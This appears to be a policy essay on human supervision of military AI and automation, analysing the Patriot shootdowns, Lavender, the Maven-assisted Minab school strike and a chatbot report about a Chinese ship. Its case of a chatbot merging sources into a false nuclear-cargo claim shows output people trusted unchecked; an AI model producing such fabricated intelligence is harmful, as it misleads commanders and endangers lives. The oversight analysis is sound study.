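Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, but these figures are probably too high. The researchers counted 516 cadet trials, close to the total of about 520 expected if they included every easier round with AI advice, not just those in which the AI disagreed with the cadet. If they did, a cadet who was already right and kept her answer when the AI agreed would count as rejecting its advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust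 of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

Rejecting a system's advice can be riskier than following it. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

A measure that makes people more sceptical can do more harm than good. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and new warnings lead officers to catch 10 more of its 50 errors but also to reject 38 more of its 950 correct outputs. This may be worthwhile if the errors could kill civilians, but not if the model forecasts demand for spare parts. Tests of such a measure should count both the extra errors people catch and the extra correct outputs they reject.

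## What has happened when supervised systems were used in operations?

Unlike the researchers in the experiments with cadets and radiologists, armed forces at war often never find out which advice was wrong, so they cannot count how often people followed it. Evidence about supervision in operations therefore comes mostly from official inquiries, leaks and journalists' anonymous sources. It covers a handful of cases in which something went badly wrong or nearly did.

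### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors. In 2003 its software followed rules that engineers had written, so it is an example of automation from before modern AI. Its operators still had to decide, sometimes within a minute, whether to trust the system's classification.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the Patriot's software had used overly broad criteria and classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and believed the missile was coming at them. They had received no valid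 reply to the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had little contact with other units because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes what happened. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby to prevent another mistaken firing. When a screen showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, a headquarters ordered the launchers to be ready, which removed this safeguard. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as it could. The people involved were on the loop and made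 no other intervention, unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, which was in the loop and approved a false classification.

Testing had already exposed both weaknesses. A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's electronic identification system had worked very poorly. The board noted that many training exercises had shown the same problem and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operational tests had also revealed misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training did not prepare the operators who were supposed to catch it. According to the British inquiry, crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

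The Defense Science Board also explained why such a system can look safe. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over some 60 Patriot units, which gave the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very unlikely error would eventually occur. An exercise with a few hundred friendly flights would probably have ended without a shootdown. But because the batteries fired at only nine real ballistic missiles during the war, the two engagements that hit friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of their 11 engagements.

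The committee recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agreed that they needed it but doubted that it would help much without better training, because people are poor at watching an automatic system for hours and then making an expert judgement in seconds.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at one point early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

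According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand. The staff concluded that about 90 percent of the people in the sample were affiliated with the groups. With a sample of 300 names, for instance, that estimate would probably be within three or four percentage points of the true figure. If the 90 percent rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were there by mistake.

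However, the figure estimates precision at only one cut-off score for counting someone as a militant, and the officers said that the cut-off changed during the war. Suppose that 90 percent of the 10,000 highest-scoring people are militants, and that a lower cut-off adds another 10,000 people, of whom only 70 percent are. The number of mistakes rises from 1,000 to 4,000, and precision falls to 80 percent. The original sample would not reveal this drop, because it contained nobody from the second group. The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. One source said that the developers had trained the system partly on data about employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as fighters. Checkers who shared the developers' definition would have counted such people as correct identifications.

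The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups had few or no women. One said he had "zero added-value as a human". This check can catch an error only when the system has picked a woman. Most of the mistakes the officers described were of other kinds, such as picking police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. If all 10 of the mistaken names in every 100 belonged to men, the check would catch none of them and the residual error rate would still be 10 percent. One officer recalled that reviewers checked more at the start and less once they came to rely on the system. People in the laboratory studies did the same with software that was usually right.

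The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Part of this disagreement is about what to call the software, since a database can also rank people. The disagreement about human review matters more. Both accounts could be accurate if the rules required an independent examination but busy units skipped it. Records of how long each approval took and what the analyst opened would settle much of this, but the military has not published them. The reporting therefore rests on the testimony of six people, who are knowledgeable and agree in important respects but could not describe every unit's practice.

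### Maven and the Minab school

The US military used Maven on a much larger scale when it went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in that time. Because the accounts give about the same round number for targets suggested and targets struck, readers can't tell from them how many suggestions people rejected.

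On the first morning Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls differ:

| Source of the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), in March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| UN and Iranian officials, according to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
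| Minab's general prosecutor in April, according to DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* | 156 | 120 students |
| Bloomberg, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The school building had once been part of a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence was built between the school and the compound, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The school had a sports field painted on the asphalt and had been visible online for years. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency's data still listed it as part of the compound. Officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to the preliminary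 findings of a military investigation that The New York Times (2026) reported in March.

Maven's exercises had given little warning of this kind of mistake because they tested whether the software could find objects in images, whereas the error at Minab was in a database entry. Better image recognition might have helped if someone had run it on current photographs, but it would not have been dependable, since commercial models marked the same school as a target when Vals AI tested them with recent photographs. The US military did have other evidence that its target data were unreliable. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing faults in the system.

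In 2019 an analyst recorded the changes at Minab in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, adds that the military used seven-year-old images.

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that the old data gave the final reviewers few grounds to question the site's military label unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. US doctrine offers a separate, optional step called target vetting, in which specialists check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Nobody has publicly established whether Central Command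 vetted this target.

Reviewers may also have been warned more directly. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform alerted users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

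### What part AI played at Minab

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, internal Pentagon investigators found that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The investigators also pointed to cuts in civilian-protection staff and to the order for an overwhelming first assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

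The former officials who spoke to Semafor blamed human error and outdated data that people had supplied. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that the main problem was the school's proximity to a military site. He had no inside knowledge of the strike, and proximity alone can't explain it if the school itself was the mistaken target, as the investigation found.

These explanations conflict less than they seem to. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not show an AI system independently deciding to attack a school. Software can still contribute to a mistake if people stop checking something because they assume the software checks it. As far as the public evidence shows, nobody had tested whether Maven could detect outdated records, and its maker says that this was not its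 job. The supervisors were relying on the software to catch errors that, under its operating concept, they were supposed to catch themselves.

If the alerts CNN described appeared in Maven, the software did flag old intelligence and people overrode it. If they appeared on another platform, people may have dismissed them there while trusting Maven to catch anything serious. The two cases need different remedies, because clearer warnings would do little for staff who ignore warnings to save time. After the attack became public, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that people had missed, according to a source cited by Bloomberg. Some targeting experts proposed an automatic comparison with public maps to the Los Angeles Times. This might well have found the school, but it would help only if commanders then allowed time to investigate what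 it found.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting career field had withered over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If he is right, the military adopted software that multiplied the number of targets while it was short of people who knew how to check them.

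The full Pentagon report could resolve some of this. In October 2026 officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Outside bodies have judged the strike on the available evidence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In a non-binding report, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike, at Lamerd.

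### Has AI targeting increased civilian deaths?

The Minab strike was one of about 13,000 in the first 38 days of the campaign. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a November article in The Intercept produced with the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) makes the broader claim that civilian deaths rose when the US military introduced AI. He also writes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

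His opening example is the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat its occupants as a threat. An exercise that scored Maven on finding vehicles would have counted the detection as a success.

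The rise in deaths is weaker evidence because other factors also affect the toll. These include the number of strikes, the kind of war, where US forces fight and how many civilian deaths commanders will accept. Cuts in civilian-protection staff, which officials mentioned in connection with Minab, also affect it. It is also hard to date when the military began using AI. Shabibi notes that new research shows it fielded many AI systems years earlier than the public knew. A comparison of deaths before and after AI may therefore count some AI-assisted strikes as pre-AI.

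The average number of civilians killed per strike can fall while the total rises. Suppose an air force carries out 1,000 strikes without AI, killing an average of 0.2 civilians per strike, or 200 in total. With AI, it carries out 3,000 strikes, killing an average of 0.1 civilians per strike, or 300 in total. Whether AI caused the extra 100 deaths depends on whether the air force would have carried out the extra strikes without it. An increase in strikes is a realistic concern. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries are using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

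Shabibi has stronger grounds for denying that Maven has a proven record of making strikes more accurate. In the only public accuracy figures for its detections, which date from 2024 or earlier, Maven did worse than soldiers. But the lack of evidence that AI reduces harm doesn't show that it increases harm. To find out, researchers would need to know which strikes began with an AI suggestion, what reviewers did with it, and how civilian deaths compared with those in similar strikes that began with a human analyst.

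### The Chinese cargo ship

A false report almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East in spring 2026. CNN broke the story on 18 September, citing four people familiar with the episode. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst working for Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

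Nobody has published any test of the chatbot for this task. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, though a former senior official said the government's own tools were mostly copies of commercial software. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying their output.

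The analyst, the first supervisor, was apparently well placed to catch the error, since the question concerned intelligence about a particular manifest. But The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst did not detect it. Using AI to write the report then made the error harder for others to notice. Commanders received a document in a familiar format and treated it as accurate. A hesitant or muddled chatbot answer might have made a reader suspicious, but using AI to write the report would have removed such signs.

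Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second claim is speculative, because a boarding could also have ended in a diplomatic protest.

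CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence originated, responded to its questions. The public account also doesn't explain why the officials re-examined the intelligence. If this check is required before every boarding, a planned safeguard worked, but if one officer just happened to be suspicious, the next false report might go unnoticed.

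CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the story, adds that several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust these tools without questioning them enough. Some experienced officials, including supporters of military AI, complained that the tools had created pressure to produce and share intelligence faster. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the programming experiment in which people missed defects in code that looked finished.

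### Which checks failed and which worked

In each case where the public record is detailed enough to tell, the person who approved the system's output either lacked the evidence that contradicted it or did not use it.

| Case | Check that failed | Evidence that could have exposed the error | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew's decision to fire | Other units' knowledge of friendly flights | The battery had little contact with them |
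| Lavender, as the officers described it | A 20-second review | Intelligence showing a shared name or a phone's new owner | Reviewers did not have to look for it |
| Minab school, 2026 | Reviews of the target's database entry | The 2019 note, recent satellite images, the school's online presence | It never reached the target database |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | The analyst's reading of the chatbot's answer | The intelligence behind the report | Officials went back to it in time |

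The officials in the ship case succeeded because they examined the source material instead of rereading the finished report. At Minab, several people reviewed the entry for a building, but they could hardly correct it while relying on the same old data. Adding another reviewer helps little unless that person has different evidence. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

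The time available also mattered, and it differed between cases. The Patriot crew believed that a missile would hit them within about a minute, so waiting seemed dangerous. A cargo ship moves slowly and a boarding takes hours to prepare, which gave officials a chance to stop the boarding. The building in Minab was a fixed target, and the hurry came from the decision to hit so many targets at once. Commanders could have left any doubtful fixed target for the second day, though they would have lost some surprise. A crew facing an incoming missile can't postpone the decision, so it depends much more on what the engineers and trainers did beforehand.

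These cases are a biased sample. When an analyst correctly rejects a false detection, there is no strike for journalists to report. Supervisors may have stopped hundreds of errors during the Iran campaign. The near miss involving the ship became public only because four people spoke to CNN, and others may never become known. Some mistaken strikes also stay hidden, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. A strike on the wrong building leaves little trace if there are no survivors to interview and nobody checks the target afterwards, and investigators are far more likely to look into a strike on a school full of children than one on a misidentified warehouse.

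For this reason, dividing the known failures by the 13,000 strikes does not give an error rate. The armed forces could get a better estimate by drawing a random sample of approved and rejected targets, including those nobody complained about, and having a separate team check each one against evidence the original reviewers did not use.

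## Under what conditions can supervision make up for an unreliable model?

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship because they could read the original intelligence and had hours in which to do it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and almost no contact with other units. How unreliable a model can be depends on how many of its errors people catch in conditions like these. Rearranging the formula for the residual error rate gives the limit:

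highest acceptable model error rate = acceptable residual error rate ÷ (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a commander will accept uncaught errors in 1 percent of cases. If supervisors catch half of the errors, the model can be wrong in up to 2 percent of cases, and if they catch 90 percent, in up to 10 percent. A model that is wrong in 40 percent of cases would need supervisors who catch 97.5 percent of its errors. The West Point cadets followed about 8 percent of the wrong advice they received, even on an easy task.

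### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs evidence that did not come from the model or from the data it used. An analyst can learn more from another unit's radar track than from a second model's summary of the same image. Independence is a matter of degree. A photograph from the same satellite an hour later can expose a misleading shadow but probably won't expose good camouflage.

A supervisor needs enough time to use the evidence, and how much depends on the check. Matching the shape of an aircraft's wing takes seconds, while finding out whether a barracks has become a clinic may take an hour and several phone calls. A deadline based on the first check would be too short for the second.

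A trained person must also be able to recognise the error. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. Whether a vehicle is a launcher is a puzzle, and an analyst can in principle verify the model's answer. What the enemy commander will do next week is closer to a mystery. Nobody can check a prediction in advance, and even afterwards, a plan that failed may still have been the best one available. An officer supervising a planning tool can therefore catch a wrong distance or an impossible fuel estimate, but may have no way to tell that its assessment of the enemy is wrong.

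Formal authority to refuse is of little use to an officer if refusing puts her at a disadvantage. If she can accept a target with one click but has to write a page to reject it, she will probably accept more doubtful targets. The same is true if her commander praises the shift that approves the most targets. Commanders can remove some of this pressure by requiring the same short explanation for either decision.

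Staff must be able to handle the number of cases, even on the busiest day. The U.S. Army's *Army summit presents lessons learned, identifies hurdles of the drone dominant future* reports that small units with drones now spot so many targets that they are overwhelming the usual ways of identifying and ranking them. Some panellists at the summit proposed using AI to address this. AI could sort the reports faster, but it could also find more targets, each of which needs a reviewer.

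Finally, it helps if people can reverse a mistake. This gives others a second chance to catch errors the supervisor misses and reduces the harm from those errors, though it does not make her better at spotting them. A supply officer can cancel a mistaken fuel order before the trucks leave, or call them back afterward.

If one condition is weak, a supervisor can miss most errors even when the other conditions are strong. Suppose that independent evidence exists for 90 percent of a model's errors. The supervisor has time to examine the evidence in 90 percent of those cases, recognises the error in 90 percent of the cases she examines, and feels free to refuse in 90 percent of the cases she recognises. She then catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent, of the model's errors. If a surge of work leaves her time to examine only 20 percent of the cases with evidence, she catches about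 15 percent, even though the other three rates are unchanged. A commander who accepts a residual error rate of 1 percent could then accept a model error rate of at most 1.2 percent, down from 2.9 percent.

### A document search, a target queue and a weapon without a link

The same model error rate can be tolerable in one use and unacceptable in another, because the conditions differ so much.

| Condition | Document search that shows its sources | Queue of proposed targets | Weapon that selects a target after losing its communications link |
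|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | The documents themselves | Only if reviewers can reach intelligence the software did not use | None, because no person sees the target |
| Time to use it | Usually minutes or hours | Depends on the numbers of targets and reviewers | None |
| Errors a trained person can see | Misquotations, but rarely missing documents | A farm truck in a sharp image, but not a building's change of use | None |
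| Freedom to refuse | The user can ignore the answer | Formal, but demand for targets may weaken it | None |
| Manageable volume | The user decides how much to ask | Only if commanders limit the queue | No review takes place |
| Reversible mistakes | Until someone acts on the answer | Until the weapon is beyond recall | Not after it strikes |

Document search software can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose an officer needs to know whether a bridge can carry a tank, and finding the answer by hand would take an hour. The software answers at once and links to an engineering report, which she can check in three minutes. If the software is wrong 20 percent of the time and she searches by hand in those cases, she spends an average of 3 + (0.2 × 60), or 15 minutes. This saves three-quarters of her time, and the check would catch any answer that the report does not support.

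Checking the linked source would not catch an omission. If the results leave out last week's report of damage to a bridge, the link will take the user to an older document that says the bridge is sound. A decision based on that document also becomes much harder to reverse once a tank column sets off. An armed force could therefore use such a tool widely to find documents, but require a separate search before anyone relied on its answer for a dangerous decision.

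Human review of a queue of targets can meet most of the conditions if the reviewers have separate intelligence, enough time and a commander who welcomes refusals. Without these, review of the same software's output can fail nearly all of them. Fixed targets such as buildings are the most favourable case, because a strike on a doubtful one can usually be delayed.

When a weapon loses its link, nobody can catch or correct the model's errors, so the residual error rate equals the model's own error rate. Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the Center for Naval Analyses, told Defense News that the drone would decide whether to strike using only the data on board, which is difficult when the battlefield is changing quickly (*European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting*, 2025).

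Earlier approval by a person helps only if the weapon attacks the target that the person approved. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, describes a drone that ranks everything it detects with a scoring formula and can switch to a higher-scoring target in mid-flight. If it loses sight of a target, it flies to the last known position and resumes the pursuit when it detects the target again with enough confidence. If an operator approves a radar vehicle and the link then fails, the drone might pursue a vehicle that the operator did not approve, either because it ranks that vehicle higher or because it mistakes a similar vehicle near the old position for the first.

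### How long each review can take

For a queue of targets, the time available per review is easy to calculate:

time per target = number of parallel lines of review × 86,400 seconds ÷ targets per day

A line of review here means one person at a time checking targets around the clock. The daily totals below are Katrina Manson's figures for Maven before and after it included language models.

| Targets a day | One line | 20 parallel lines |
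|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |

These figures show how much staff time supervision would require. They do not show how long anyone spent on a target in Iran or elsewhere, because the real number of reviewers is not public and not every target that software processes reaches the final stage of approval. Running twenty lines continuously in eight-hour shifts would take 60 people, before allowing for meals, leave or illness. If two people had to review each target independently, the same staff would have half as long for each one.

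In 17 seconds, a reviewer can glance at an image and its label. In 86 seconds, she can perhaps also read a short summary. Six minutes might be enough to open one source and check its date. Twenty-nine minutes would let her compare old and new images and ask another unit what it knows. None of these times is enough for every target, since the other unit may take a day to reply.

The average of 29 minutes per target also depends on targets arriving evenly through the day. If half of a day's 1,000 targets reach the 20 lines within four hours, reviewers have just under 10 minutes for each of those. An armed force that plans its staffing around the daily average will be short of reviewers during an opening assault, when the pressure to approve targets is probably greatest.

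It would be safer to establish how long a proper check takes and then calculate the staff needed. If a check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets a day require 21 reviewers on duty at all times, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. At 5,000 targets a day, the requirement rises to 105 reviewers on duty and 315 people in total. A force with fewer reviewers would have to reduce the number of targets or accept that some will not be properly checked.

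Reviewers can use their time better by spending more of it on difficult targets. Twenty lines provide 480 hours of review a day. If 100 of the 1,000 targets are close to homes, schools or hospitals and receive two hours each, the other 900 still get almost 19 minutes each. This works only if the force can identify the difficult targets beforehand. If an old target record omits a nearby school, that target would get the shorter review, so the sorting also needs a source other than the target database, such as a current public map.

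### Operating limits as a safeguard

Operating limits, such as a permitted area or type of target, can protect people when nobody can supervise, mostly by reducing the system's opportunities to make a harmful mistake.

Suppose a weapon mistakes one in every 100 civilian trucks it encounters for a target, and each encounter is independent. The chance that it makes at least one mistake is about 3 percent in an area with three trucks and about 87 percent in an area with 200, even though the model is the same. People can also choose the area in advance, when they have time to study it and can communicate with everyone who knows it.

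A Swedish test in January 2026 combined limits of this kind with supervision. A drone carrying Scaleout's software searched for targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) mentions a human-drawn map in its headline and parameters set by people in its text. A pilot stood by, and the communications link remained available throughout. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the mission took less than 320 seconds and did not depend on communications.

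The test therefore shows that the drone could complete this mission without help. It is weaker evidence of how safe the same drone would be after an enemy jammed its link, because the standby pilot could not then intervene. Only the mission's limits would remain, and how well they prevented harm would depend on who or what was inside the area. Organisers can control that on a test range, but in a war a farmer can drive into an area that was empty when an officer drew its boundary.

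Short missions help with this problem. Scaleout's February post describes a flight, treated by Tom's Hardware as a separate demonstration, at about 20 metres per second. At that speed, a drone covers about 12 kilometres in ten minutes. Limiting how long it may search after losing its link would reduce both the ground it covers and the time in which the area can change.

A model's errors can also weaken the limits. Scaleout's software estimates a target's distance by comparing its size in the image with the known size of that type of vehicle. If it mistakes a 12-metre civilian lorry 400 metres away for a 6-metre command vehicle, it will estimate the distance as 200 metres. With the boundary 300 metres ahead, it would wrongly place the lorry inside the permitted area. A limit on the drone's own position would avoid this error, but it would need navigation that still works under jamming.

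Scaleout reports that its position estimates came within one or two metres of the target, but it gives no rate of misidentification, and a drone that precise can still hit the wrong vehicle. The company acknowledges that camouflage and new kinds of target will degrade its models, and says it can send updated models to whole swarms without manual intervention. These updates would help drones keep up with a changing enemy, but testers would have to confirm the operating limits again after each one.

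The British Army's *Strength in swarms* compares human control of a drone swarm to giving a soldier orders beforehand. The comparison is useful because in both cases a commander sets the task and its limits before losing direct control. But a soldier may realise that an order no longer makes sense when a family walks into the area, whereas a drone will respond to the family only if its designers prepared it to and its model recognises them.

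Limiting the task also helps with office software. A former chief AI officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that the government should accredit models for specific uses instead of approving them for every use. He suggests that a general model might organise the work while separately tested tools carry it out. For example, a language model could pass a request for a travel time to a route calculator instead of inventing the answer, although it could still send the calculator the wrong starting point.

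### Does the model have to be reliable by itself?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks a model should meet a standard of its own before anyone relies on it. According to the institute's account, she told DefenseScoop that the commercial models the Pentagon had contracted from four companies would probably not meet the usual defence thresholds for critical military work. She said testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than those contracts allowed, and she called independent assessment of suppliers' claims a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

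Independent testing has a clear advantage over relying on supervisors, because a model's error rate under fixed conditions does not change when the night shift is short-staffed, while the share of errors that supervisors catch may. An independent assessor can also look for weaknesses that a user could never see, such as tampering. Khlaaf's example was xAI's Grok, which produced antisemitic content after the company changed the model's standing instructions. A supervisor would have noticed that output, but might miss a subtler change that made an intelligence summary favour one conclusion.

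A single threshold for every use would still reject useful tools. The officer checking a bridge saves most of her time with a search tool that is wrong in a fifth of cases, but the same error rate would be intolerable in a weapon with no communications link. Khlaaf does accept that certain experimental and research projects might not need such assessments. Her argument is much stronger when supervisors cannot check the model, because the model's performance then determines the result.

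Pfaff would judge the human-machine team rather than the model alone. He accepts that reliability is a good standard for models that classify vehicles or summarise information, but thinks it works badly for plans and predictions, which nobody can score against a known answer. For these, he proposes asking whether the team perceives the relevant facts, produces plausible explanations and revises them after feedback. Commanders already judge combat units this way, by how their parts work together.

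Judging the officers and the software as a team makes sense for a planning staff. An awkward suggestion from the software may lead officers to a better plan even if they reject it, and scoring the model alone would miss that benefit. But a plan also contains many claims that have right answers, such as distances, unit names and the fuel a vehicle needs. Testers can measure the model's errors on those claims and judge the team on the rest.

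Feedback is a harder problem for Pfaff's approach. He compares trust in such a system to a predator's trust in its senses, which only have to lead to enough successful hunts for it to survive. A predator knows at once when its prey has escaped, and it loses a meal as a result. But an officer who approves a strike on the wrong house may never learn of the mistake, and the people harmed are others. Judging the team therefore works best where mistakes soon become obvious and people can recover from them.

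### The case for fielding early

The Pentagon's leaders argue that waiting is dangerous too. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, says the department has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. In a strategy memo signed in January 2026, the department calls AI adoption "a race", as GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports. The department also gave its leading AI projects six months to hold a first demonstration by users, with monthly progress demonstrations to senior officials (Department of War, 2026).

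Ordinary soldiers using a model reveal faults that engineers would not think to look for, as they did at Scarlet Dragon when the weather changed. People also make mistakes without AI, so delaying a good tool also harms people. If a tool would prevent two mistaken strikes a month, six months of extra testing would allow twelve strikes that it would have prevented. In *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, Jacobs reports that Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who co-wrote the paper on the aircraft-identification experiments, argues that the US needs military AI to stay competitive. But Horowitz also says it is difficult to verify that these models behave reliably and securely.

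That difficulty weakens the argument against delay. If the tool would cause two mistaken strikes a month instead of preventing two, fielding it six months early would cause twelve, and only testing can show which effect it would have. Developers can also learn only so much from use, because they may never hear about the errors that soldiers miss.

Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Secretary of War Pete Hegseth as saying that "speed wins" and that the department now treats barriers in test and evaluation as operational risks. Some tests are needlessly slow, and removing duplicated paperwork would help. Hegseth also asked for monthly figures on how quickly the department deploys AI. Those figures would not measure whether supervisors were catching the AI's errors, so a programme could look better each month while its supervision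 got worse. Early fielding is easiest to defend for tools like the document search, where users can find most mistakes with little effort and before anyone is harmed.

### Which uses to rule out

Anthropic distinguishes between military uses of its models. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that US agencies already used Claude for military tasks including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. He supported partially autonomous weapons and said that fully autonomous ones, which select and engage targets without a person, might prove critical for defence. But he called today's frontier models "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving their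 reliability, and that the department had not accepted.

The six conditions support much of this. A staff officer can often check an analysis or a plan, but nobody can correct a fully autonomous weapon. The judgement is also about present technology, so better models could change it.

The Pentagon's objection was about who should decide how the military uses AI models. It asked AI companies to allow all lawful uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A military that depends on a supplier has reason to worry if the supplier can refuse a lawful use. Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions, but a company that thinks its product is unsafe for a task also has reason not to supply it for that task.

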